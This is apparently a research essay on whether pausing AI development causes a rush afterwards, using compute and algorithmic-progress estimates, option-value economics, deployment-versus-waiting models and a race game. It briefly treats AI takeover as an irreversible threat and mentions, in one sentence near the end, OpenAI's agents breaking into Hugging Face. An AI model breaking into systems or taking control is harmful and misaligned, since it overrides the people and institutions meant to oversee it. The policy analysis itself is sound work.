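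The weapons laboratories had a large stock of designs and resumed testing with no new limits, while the biologists had almost no stock and resumed work under rules. The overhang argument would predict this, but two cases can't separate the effect of the stock from the effect of the rules.

### Does AI progress come from compute or from methods?

If AI progress comes mainly from compute, the stock of chips limits how large the rush after a pause can be. If it comes mainly from better methods, the size of the rush depends on whether researchers can keep finding methods during the pause, which depends on how large their experiments have to be.

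Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities at Anthropic in recent years. The evidence includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, brought big gains with little change in loss.

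Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figure of 10²⁶ operations covers most of the year's Claude models, though a commenter on backslashN's post noted that the largest may have used more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the split across the industry. It combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To estimate compute's contribution, the paper used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family share a training recipe but vary in size, so differences in their capability come mostly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

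The researchers credited the rest of the yearly gain, about 0.3 units or a little over half, to methods. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year (*e*^(0.297/0.168)). These estimates are very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the fall could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold a year, and the yearly gain from methods anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

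### Can researchers find methods without large experiments?

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method helps equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Ho had also worked on an earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which judged gains that depend on scale to be negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite.

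They started with a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They then trained models of different sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments. When they extended the trend to 2023 training runs, even an early Transformer had an advantage of about 350-fold. In their reconstruction, 88% of the gains (measured in logarithms) come from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

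Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make good methods harder to discover as well as less useful. This weakens the overhang argument, since fewer methods would accumulate during a pause. But the finding could also strengthen the argument, because a method that looks modest under a cap on compute may be very valuable once companies can train larger models. A pause might therefore end with fewer new methods but a larger gain from each.

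Their evidence has limits. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the extension to 2023 covers many thousandfold more compute, and the study leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven recent gains. But a figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with their finding. The compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is much slower than sixfold a year, as one would expect if methods help less at small scales, although predicting text and passing tests are different measures.

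Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks scale matters less than this suggests. In an example with invented numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026), a company measures its new methods on this year's training run, which is three times larger than last year's. The new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but at last year's scale they are 2.5 times as efficient. Measuring at the larger scale overstates the gain, but not by much, because companies probably measure every few months and compute grows little in between.

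People outside the companies can mostly only guess how large the experiments have to be. One guess is that researchers usually need at least a hundredth of the final run's compute to show that a new method works. If so, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would still let them test methods for runs of 10²⁷, more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models took. A cap on single training runs would then do little to stop new methods from accumulating.

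A limit on all research compute would slow progress more. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a pause cut research compute to a tenth and every researcher kept working, progress would continue at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. Researchers could partly compensate for the lost compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

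### How large would the rush be?

Ho and colleagues' scale gives a rough estimate for a three-year pause in which a dollar comes to buy 3.3 times as much computing power but nobody stockpiles chips. The extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 3.3, or 0.2 units, which is about four months of ordinary progress. It equals ten months of growth in compute, but compute accounts for less than half of progress. Better methods could add as much as 0.9 units.

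| Work on methods during a three-year pause | Capability gain available at the end | Ordinary progress it equals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 units | 4 months |
| Continues with a tenth of the research compute | 0.5 units | 11 months |
| Continues at full speed | 1.1 units | 24 months |

The bottom row is the least certain. It runs from 11 months to the full three years across the range that Ho and colleagues give for methods. It also assumes that researchers can find methods just as well without training larger models, which Gundlach and colleagues' work makes doubtful. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through the pause, every row would gain about six months.

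The speed of the rush matters as much as its size, and the nearest precedent comes from AI. In 2024 companies began to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. Although nobody had paused work, companies had far more compute than the new method was using. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimated that they could use about 30 times as much as OpenAI's o3 had taken. Ho and colleagues' data show the pace of progress nearly doubling at around that time, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, which is far from an overnight jump.

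That comparison is suggestive at best. The change in the data falls in April 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out, and the detection method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. If progress after a pause also ran at twice its usual speed, developers would need 11 months to work through a stock worth 11 months of progress, and people would have half the usual time to react to each advance during that period. Nuclear testing resumed at 1.6 to 3.8 times its old rate, so progress could also run faster than that.

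The evidence therefore supports a partial catch-up. After a three-year pause, the catch-up would probably be worth a few months of ordinary progress if the pause covered research on methods, and one to two years if it did not. It would probably take months to arrive. These are loose estimates, and a full catch-up is still possible if companies stockpile both chips and methods. Heninger's "No" is a reason to doubt that a full catch-up is the normal result, but it is based on too few real pauses to rule one out.

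Short pauses may not soon show whether paused technologies catch up in a rush. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks. If progress later ran at double speed, the company would make up the lost time in six weeks, but Ho and colleagues' method needs two to three months to detect a doubling.

History is least helpful for predicting what follows a pause that ends close to takeoff, because AI can help design better AI in a way that technologies such as jet cars can't improve themselves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff if each one-unit rise in capability on Epoch AI's index (a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale) made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it has been rising.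 Below the 15% threshold, a rush should fade as developers use up the stock built up during the pause. Above it, the stock could carry AI past the old trend, and its size would no longer limit how far progress went.

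## How is the chance to learn before deciding given a value?

How much a lost month of takeoff matters depends on what people could have learned in that month and whether they could have acted on it. Economists began to put a value on such chances in two 1974 papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop wild land when it doesn't yet know what the land is worth and could never restore it afterward. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

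A planner using ordinary cost-benefit analysis estimates the average value of the road and of the forest, and chooses the larger. But in ten years the planner may know much more about the forest, and that knowledge is useful only if the forest is still standing. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Keeping the forest for now has some extra value, which economists call option value, because it leaves the planner free to choose either way later. Option value measures how much better one expects to do by keeping a later choice open than by committing now.

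### A technology that may be dangerous

Suppose a company has a new technology that has an 80% chance of being benign and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Deploying it is worth 100 if it is benign and −300 if it is dangerous, in units that could stand for money or lives. Once the company has deployed it everywhere, nobody can take it back. Deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Abandoning it is worth 0, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead.

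If the company could find out immediately and for free which kind of technology it had, it would deploy a benign one and shelve a dangerous one. It could then expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The chance to learn before choosing is therefore worth 60, even though the technology is no better than before.

The general rule is short. Write *θ* for the unknown fact and *v*(*a*, *θ*) for the value of action *a* when that fact holds. Then

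E[max *v*(*a*, *θ*)] ≥ max E[*v*(*a*, *θ*)]

where E is the average over everything *θ* might be and max picks the best action. On the left, somebody learns the fact and then chooses. On the right, they choose first. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has learned something can still do what they would have done without it. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the news.

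Real investigations take time and miss things. Suppose that studying the technology first delays everything, at a cost of a tenth of its value, and spots the danger 30% of the time when there is one. The company shelves the technology if the study finds danger and otherwise deploys it. Studying first is then worth

0.9 × (80 − 60 × 0.7) = 34.2

where 60 is the expected loss from danger (0.2 × 300) and 0.7 is the share of it that the study misses. If *W* is the value of waiting and choosing later, and *C* is the best that one can do by deciding now, the option value is *W* − *C*, or 34.2 − 20 = 14.2.

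The result depends heavily on delay causing little loss. If the loss is one tenth, even a study that caught 4% of dangers would be worth waiting for. With a 30% catch rate, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 47%. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that a company should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

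### Factories and forests

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought these ideas to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's earlier survey, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86.

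A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A company that could build a factory holds something similar, which economists call a real option. As with a financial option, more uncertainty makes it more valuable. If next year's price were either $190 or $10, building now would still be worth $300, because the average price is the same, but waiting would be worth about $586. The company would earn more if the price rose, and could still choose not to build if it fell.

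Pindyck points out that a company that can't build later should build today, since it has no option to wait that it would lose by building. Irreversibility matters less the less time a company has to delay and the more delay costs. One of his examples is a market with room for only one firm and a competitor about to enter, which is roughly how some AI companies describe their position.

The business and environmental versions of option value measure different things, as Traeger (2013) showed in *What's the Option?*. The environmental version, called "quasi-option value", compares two people who both wait, one who expects to learn and one who does not. The business version, from Dixit and Pindyck, compares keeping the choice open with the best now-or-never decision. The two are easy to confuse, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,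 concluded that they were equivalent.

In the technology example, waiting without learning anything is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. The quasi-option value is 34.2 − 18 = 16.2, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 14.2. The difference of 2 is the value lost through the delay itself. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is also 14.2 here.

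The distinction can change the advice on whether to wait. Suppose the delay halved every payoff instead of reducing it by a tenth. Waiting would be worth 10 without learning and 19 with it, so the quasi-option value would be 9. But committing now would be worth 20, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero. A pause can therefore be a mistake even when it has option value in the environmental sense.

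These values vary widely in practice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that might help breeders produce corn that regrows every year. They assumed a 25% chance that protecting its habitat would bring any benefit. On average, the future benefits were worth $3.11 billion if the land was developed and $0.76 billion if it was preserved. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so developers should have gone ahead only if the immediate gain was larger than that.

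The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit analysis manual, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. It also describes a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. People wanted compensation for committing now instead of learning for another year, and the amount was more than 75% of the total they were willing to pay, though this figure is uncertain because only 158 people took part.

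### Learning by going in steps

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's theory covers learning by waiting, or finding out about dangers through study and the passage of time. Fisher and Hanemann explicitly assume that learning does not depend on development. This assumption suits wild plants, since botanists learn about them by searching and testing, and clearing the land would only destroy the evidence. The case for building AI early assumes learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology's dangers by scaling it up or deploying it.

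Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note in a footnote that the case for controlling pollution gets weaker if leaving it uncontrolled produces useful information, and stronger if controlling it does. Economists have since built models of AI around the question of which choice produces useful information. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a related rule for companies adopting AI, which is that a small trial is better than waiting only if what it teaches is worth more than it costs.

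Suppose the company deploys its technology in steps. If the technology is dangerous, a warning appears 70% of the time before the point of no return, and the company acts on it in time with probability *r*. Going in steps is worth

20 + 60 × 0.7 × *r* = 20 + 42*r*.

A company that nearly always reacts in time (*r* = 0.9) can expect 57.8, while one that seldom does (*r* = 0.2) can expect 28.4, less than the 34.2 from studying first. The two methods have the same expected value at *r* = 14.2 ÷ 42, or about 0.34.

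The formula leaves out false alarms and any harm done before the company stops. It also assumes that deploying in steps brings the benefits as quickly as full deployment would, and that delay makes both disasters and benefits a tenth smaller. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Study first | Go in steps | Steps win if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 20 + 42*r* | 0.34 |
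| Both methods give a false alarm for 10% of benign technologies | 27.0 | 20 + 34*r* | 0.21 |
| Delay shrinks the benefits but not the disaster | 30.0 | 20 + 42*r* | 0.24 |
| Going in steps costs 5% in delay | 34.2 | 19 + 39.9*r* | 0.38 |
| A third of the harm happens before the stop | 34.2 | 20 + 28*r* | 0.51 |

False alarms favour steps here only because the example assumes that the company obeys every alarm from the study but ignores some of the live ones. That assumption matters more than the false alarms. If the company obeyed both kinds of alarm with the same probability *r*, studying first would be worth 0.9 × (20 + 18*r*), or 18 + 16.2*r*, and steps would be worth more at every value of *r*.

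So in this example, the case for studying first depends on people heeding a study more reliably than a live warning. They may well do so, because a company that sees bad study results can take its time to decide and only has to refrain from starting, while a live warning requires it to stop something customers already use, possibly within days. But an accident that everyone can see may persuade people who would have dismissed a laboratory result, and a company racing a rival may ignore both.

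### Doing both

The company could also study first and then deploy in steps. If live warnings catch 70% of the dangers that the study missed, this plan is worth 0.9 × (38 + 29.4*r*), or about 34.2 + 26.5*r*.

| *r* | Study first | Go in steps | Study, then go in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 39.5 |
| 0.5 | 34.2 | 41.0 | 47.4 |
| 0.9 | 34.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 |

Doing both always beats studying alone, and it beats going in steps alone unless *r* is above about 0.91. (If the dangers that escape a study also tend to escape live monitoring, the advantage over steps shrinks.)

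The overhang argument is a reason to doubt that AI developers can have both time to prepare and time to react, since a faster takeoff after years of study would lower *r*. If *r* starts at 0.9, a drop of even 0.01 makes it better for the company to skip the study. If *r* starts at 0.5, it can fall to about 0.26 before that happens. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger in a world that already reacts well to warnings than in one that reacts badly. Preparation can also raise *r*, by putting people and rules in place before a warning arrives.

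### When news is worth having

According to Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper, future news has no economic value if it is uninformative or if people are not free to act on it. News that comes after the point of no return falls into the second case.

News can be informative and still not change a decision. Suppose a free, instant test flags 30% of dangerous technologies and 25% of benign ones. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 20% to 23%, but deploying would still be worth about 8 on average. The company should therefore deploy whatever the result, which makes the test worthless. If the test still flagged 30% of dangerous technologies, an alarm would justify not deploying only if the test flagged fewer than 22.5% of benign ones.

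Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if, once the authorities fail to act in it, the authorities expect that acting later would never be worthwhile, whatever they learn. Their main example is a polluted lake. If sewage feeds the algae for long enough, the trout may never recover, even in clean water, because another fish has taken their place. A decision is economically irreversible if nobody would ever choose to reverse it, even if they could. For example, building a steel mill on the shore is economically irreversible if converting it into something else, such as a bowling alley, would never pay.

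An AI system that runs hospitals and power grids could pass a critical point even while its off switch still worked, if switching it off would do more harm than anyone was willing to accept.

The 1986 paper also explains why option value gives no simple argument against early steps. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for control, because any news after it comes too late. But if the irreversible damage sets in only after a lag, the authorities can leave pollution uncontrolled for one period, learn something and still act in the next. The prospect of learning may then strengthen or weaken the case for immediate control. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that it would usually strengthen the case, but left the question to studies of particular cases.

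Defenders of gradual deployment rely on that lag. An early step closes off few choices if the point of no return is several steps away, but the last step before that point closes off all of them, and people may be unable to tell which step is the last.

### Why expected learning can mean less caution now

Economists call it the irreversibility effect when the prospect of better information makes people choose more flexibility today. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the 1974 papers had proved this effect only for special cases. Many economists took those papers to imply that people who expect to learn more about a danger should take stronger precautions now. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), describe this as a common view among people advising governments on climate policy.

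A change to the technology example shows how it can fail. Suppose the company can remove the danger completely with a safeguard that costs 10 now or 15 after deployment. If the company will learn nothing more, it should pay 10 now, because the expected loss from the danger is 60. If the company is certain to learn in time whether the technology is dangerous, it should wait, because it will pay 15 in only one case out of five, an average of 3. In this example, the prospect of learning is a reason for less caution now.

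But waiting is better only if the company is very likely to respond in time. If it learns of the danger and adds the safeguard in time with probability *q*, waiting costs 60 − 57*q* on average, which is below 10 only if *q* is above about 0.88.

Epstein's general test concerns how much one more unit of today's action adds to future value. Better information pushes people's later beliefs towards certainty, one way or the other. People should do less of the action today if this spreading of beliefs lowers the average value of an extra unit, and more if it raises it. The direction can vary even within one simple problem. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. The prospect of learning makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily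 do the machines' job, and more if they can't.

Climate change is a harder case than the forest because emissions add directly to later damage as well as removing choices, and people can respond by cutting emissions faster. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming fails both of Epstein's conditions, so his test is inconclusive. When they added learning to a model with real data, the best policy for most settings was to cut emissions less now than if no learning were expected.

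Precautions can also be irreversible. Kolstad (1996) describes a dilemma in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, where society may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be wasted. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) makes the same point about large investments in low-emission technology, which investors could not recover if the science or the policy changed.

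People's attitudes to risk matter too. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two strategies for a substance that may prove toxic. Under "learn then act", people wait to cut back until they know how much they need to. But people who plan to adjust to the news also take on more risk in the meantime, because they will use more of the substance if the news is good. That favours "act then learn", in which they cut back early as a kind of saving against a riskier future.

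In the model, expected learning justifies earlier precautions only if prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. For a standard family of preferences in which relative risk aversion is a constant *γ*, this condition holds only when *γ* is below 1. Many economic models set *γ* at 1 or higher, which would imply less precaution now.

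Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the exceptions. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' condition is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary, and they consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but not if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Gollier and Treich are more sceptical in a later book chapter, where they say that a general rule of keeping more flexibility under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

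The disagreement is mostly about choices of degree. The 1974 result still holds for an all-or-nothing choice when waiting brings learning, and whether to release a system that might permanently take control is close to such a choice. How much compute to hold back this year and how much to spend on safeguards are choices of degree. For these, the prospect of learning can be a reason to do more now or to do less, so anyone who invokes option value has to work through the particular case.

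### Waiting can be irreversible too

The OECD notes that both acting on climate change and delaying action have irreversible effects, because money spent on control cannot be recovered and warming continues while people wait. Delaying a useful technology can also do irreversible harm. If the technology would cure diseases, some patients will die while it is being studied. Advice to keep options open cannot settle such a case by itself, because acting and waiting each close some options.

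The size of the loss from delay then matters. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. If the technology's whole benefit lay in saving people now living, a year of delay would lose roughly 1% of it, and the one-tenth loss in the example would correspond to a delay of more than ten years. If the benefits also reached future generations, a year of delay would lose a smaller share of the total. This estimate leaves out other possible harms from delay, such as a less careful rival taking the lead.

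The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats both reversibility and the losses from delay as matters of degree. Waiting often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes means missing an important opportunity altogether. The post adds that delay can be better only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

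Even a productive study should therefore end at some point. Suppose each year of study uncovers 30% of the dangers not yet found, and each year of delay reduces the remaining value by a tenth. One year of study is worth 34.2, two years 41.0, three years 43.3 and four years 43.0. The company should deploy after the third year, although a fourth would still uncover some dangers. If the company found nothing in the second year, perhaps because the systems worth studying did not exist yet, waiting would only cut the value from 34.2 to 30.8.

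## When is it better to learn by deploying AI than by waiting?

Economists who model AI disagree about how fast to deploy it, in large part because they make opposite assumptions about where information about its dangers comes from.

### If time brings the news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the dangers as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. A disaster harms every sector that has switched, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. If a disaster is going to happen, its date doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched.

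Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, even if nobody is using the technology. In the paper's example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and one that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and to 3% after forty. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

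Society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. In the example, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse for any sector stuck with the technology. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by waiting a few years. Under the paper's formula, the first sectors should switch to the faster-improving technology after about 9 years rather than 18, but only about 30% of sectors should have switched after 40 years, compared with nearly 80% for the slower-improving one. If the harm would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

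These results depend heavily on the assumption that use of the technology doesn't affect when the disaster happens. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they grant that early adoption might teach people more, or add to the risk. The technology also improves by 3.8% a year while it sits unused, so after 40 years it is about 4.6 times as capable, and a sector that switches then takes on all of that improvement at once. Defenders of an early start worry about this kind of overhang, but it does little damage in the model because people have been learning throughout the wait.

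### If only use brings the news

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that one assumption. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Li Gan, whose models also appear in this debate.) In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of use society allows, as a share of full use. If nobody uses AI during a pause, nobody learns whether it is harmful.

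The payoffs from the earlier technology example show how this works: full use is worth 100 per period if the technology is benign and −300 if it is harmful. Suppose the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. With no chance to learn, use is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, *μ*, is below 25%. If people can learn and then withdraw the technology, full use in the first period is worth

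100 − 400*μ* + 0.9 × 100 × (1 − *μ*)

which is positive up to a probability of about 39%. So people who expect to lose from the first period should sometimes deploy the technology everywhere anyway, in order to find out. Gans's general threshold is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *δ* the weight on the second period. (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own algebra gives a plus.)

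The answer changes a good deal if use is irreversible, meaning that people can expand it but never reduce it. Early use then commits them as well as teaching them something. If they allow a share *x* of full use in the first period, the value of learning is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). This value is zero with no use, because nobody learns, and with full use, because nothing remains to decide. The table gives the best share in the first period.

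| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning through use, can withdraw | Learning through use, can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When people can't withdraw the technology, the prospect of learning makes optimists more cautious and mild pessimists bolder. With these payoffs, the second effect covers only probabilities between 25% and about 28.5%.

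A pause looks better if laboratory tests can find the harm before the AI is deployed. If the probability of harm is 20% and the rollout can't be reversed, waiting one period for laboratory results is better than the 69% rollout only if the tests find more than about 47% of dangers. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the thing being studied behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond. In schools, for example, generative AI may make assessment harder and discourage students at first, but also give them new ways to learn over a longer period. A short trial could detect the early harms and miss the later benefit.

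Gans's assumption about scale favors wide deployment because it implies that a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals only a tenth of harms. Small trials may reveal a much larger share. When the probability of harm is 30% and people can withdraw the technology, such a trial is better than full use if it reveals more than about 78% of harms.

The bigger limitation is that Gans's model always has a second period, in which people can notice harm and respond to it. That is reasonable for the harms Gans has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not for an AI takeover. The first clear evidence of harm from a takeover may come after people can no longer withdraw the technology, and then the results for a technology they can withdraw don't apply.

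### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. On a graph of the technology's scale over time, a company's path can rise or stay level, but it can't fall, because scaling up is irreversible.

Moving up or to the right on the graph never reduces the information available, but some points can't be ranked by how much they reveal. Running a large system this year may reveal things that running a small one until next year would not, and vice versa. Running the large system until next year may reveal more than both combined, because some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for a while.

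Deploying slowly keeps open the option of halting at a low level. Suppose decisive news will arrive next year. If it is bad, a company at 80% of full scale in the running example is permanently stuck with a loss of 240 a year, and one at 40% with a loss of 120 a year. If the news is good, the slower company has given up 40 for one year and can then catch up.

This option is hard for a regulator to use because the company may know more than she does and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology by each date if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. The company may go slower but may not exceed that level. The limit changes as news arrives.

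They prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator steering directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit never delivers less. The company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, so it is at least as keen to scale up. If it still stays below the limit, its reasons for caution must be strong enough that society would want it to hold back too. The company's extra knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

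A second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. It shows that, of all the rules with the guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions: there is one company, it knows everything the regulator knows, and the regulator can measure scale and enforce the limit. They also assume that the technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale, and that more of it is always better or always worse. This excludes the case many people fear, in which today's AI systems are useful but much stronger ones would be disastrous. "Worst case" here refers only to the company's knowledge and motives. The regulator still has to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on that estimate.

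The theorems also favour a cap over a tax, but they don't show that the cap should be low. If all the useful information came from scaling, the best cap could rise very quickly and would hardly slow anyone. If it came mostly from the passage of time, the best cap would start low. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In any case, a good outcome is weak evidence against a precaution, because the risk may have been real even if no harm followed.

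### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Once several companies are racing, none of them can decide alone how fast the technology arrives. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor gives them no reason to wait. The model has two rivals who can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *π* it is safe and worth *V* to whoever deploys first. Otherwise both lose *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, and the argument goes as follows:

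1. The rival who deploys first can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
2. The rival who waits gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, and so can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*.
3. A company is indifferent between leading and following when *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = −(1 − *π*)*D*.
4. The catastrophe term is the same on both sides, so it drops out, leaving *V* = *I*/*π*.

Above that value, each company would rather lead than follow, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In it, companies rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. If *I* is 10, *π* is 80% and *D* is 300, the region runs from 12.5 to 87.5. If *D* is 3,000, it runs from 12.5 to 762.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger but doesn't make companies more careful.

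Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike avoids the war, so the catastrophe term appears only in the value of striking and does not cancel when the two options are compared. The larger the catastrophe, the more a country would need to gain from a first strike to justify it.

The algebra is correct, but step 2 assumes a lot. It takes for granted that if one company holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. The company is comparing "we deploy" with "they deploy", and "nobody deploys yet" is missing. Suppose instead that when a company waits, its rival deploys with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing happens and both get zero for now. The threshold becomes

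*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

and the catastrophe cancels completely only if *p* is exactly 1.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this company waits | Threshold when *D* = 300 | Threshold when *D* = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 87.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 387.5 |
| 0% | 87.5 | 762.5 |

If there is even a 10% chance that the rival holds back, the prospect of a large enough catastrophe strongly deters a company from deploying. Inside the suicide region, two companies will both wait if each expects the other to wait, because deploying would lose them money, but both will deploy if each expects the other to deploy. The difficulty is reaching the good outcome, in which both wait.

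In a 2025 RAND model, rivals cooperate stably once the danger outweighs the prize. Tan replies that this model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in Tan's game the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration as given. That may describe some rivals well, but then they race because of their beliefs about each other, and the threat of a shared catastrophe only fails to stop them.

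We can also learn little about option value from this game, although Tan presents it as a real-options model. The thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves pricing the option to wait for future work. A company that waits in this game can never use anything it learns.

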